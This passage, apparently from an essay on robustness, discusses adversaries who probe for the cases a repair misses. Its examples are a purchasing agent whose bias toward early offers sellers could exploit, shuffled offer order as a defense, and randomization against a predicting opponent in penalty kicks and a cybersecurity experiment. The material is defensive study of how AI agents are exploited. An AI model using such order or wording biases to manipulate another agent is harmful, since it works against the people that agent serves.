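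The Go defenses generalized much less well, even from one ring of stones to another. An important difference is that nobody in Cherry and colleagues' experiment was searching for the participants' remaining flaws. A repair that covers 95 percent of similar cases is excellent when the next case comes up by chance, but an adversary will seek out the other 5 percent.

Some repairs work by removing the information the exploiter relies on. If a purchasing agent receives the offers in a random order, with no record of when each arrived, sellers gain nothing by being first, whatever the model's bias. This requires no extra reasoning and protects against every attack based on order, including ones nobody has thought of, but it doesn't protect against attacks based on wording.

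Randomness can be a defense against exploitation. Suppose a goalkeeper saves every penalty when he dives to the correct side and none when he doesn't. If a player shoots left 70 percent of the time, a keeper who notices can save 70 percent of her shots by always diving left. If she picks a side at random with equal odds, he can save only half on average, however well he studies her. She would get the worst possible score for scatter on a test that repeated the same question. But her choices are consistent with maximizing utility, since both sides are equally good against a keeper who can't predict her.

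In the experiments in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, people became less predictable when they knew their opponent was a program trying to predict them, and the program lost much of its advantage. Some began to play almost randomly, others started predicting the program, and some remained easy to predict. A computer can randomize much more reliably than a person. But against an opponent trying to predict it, a machine that used more computation to settle on one best answer every time could do worse than one that chose at random.
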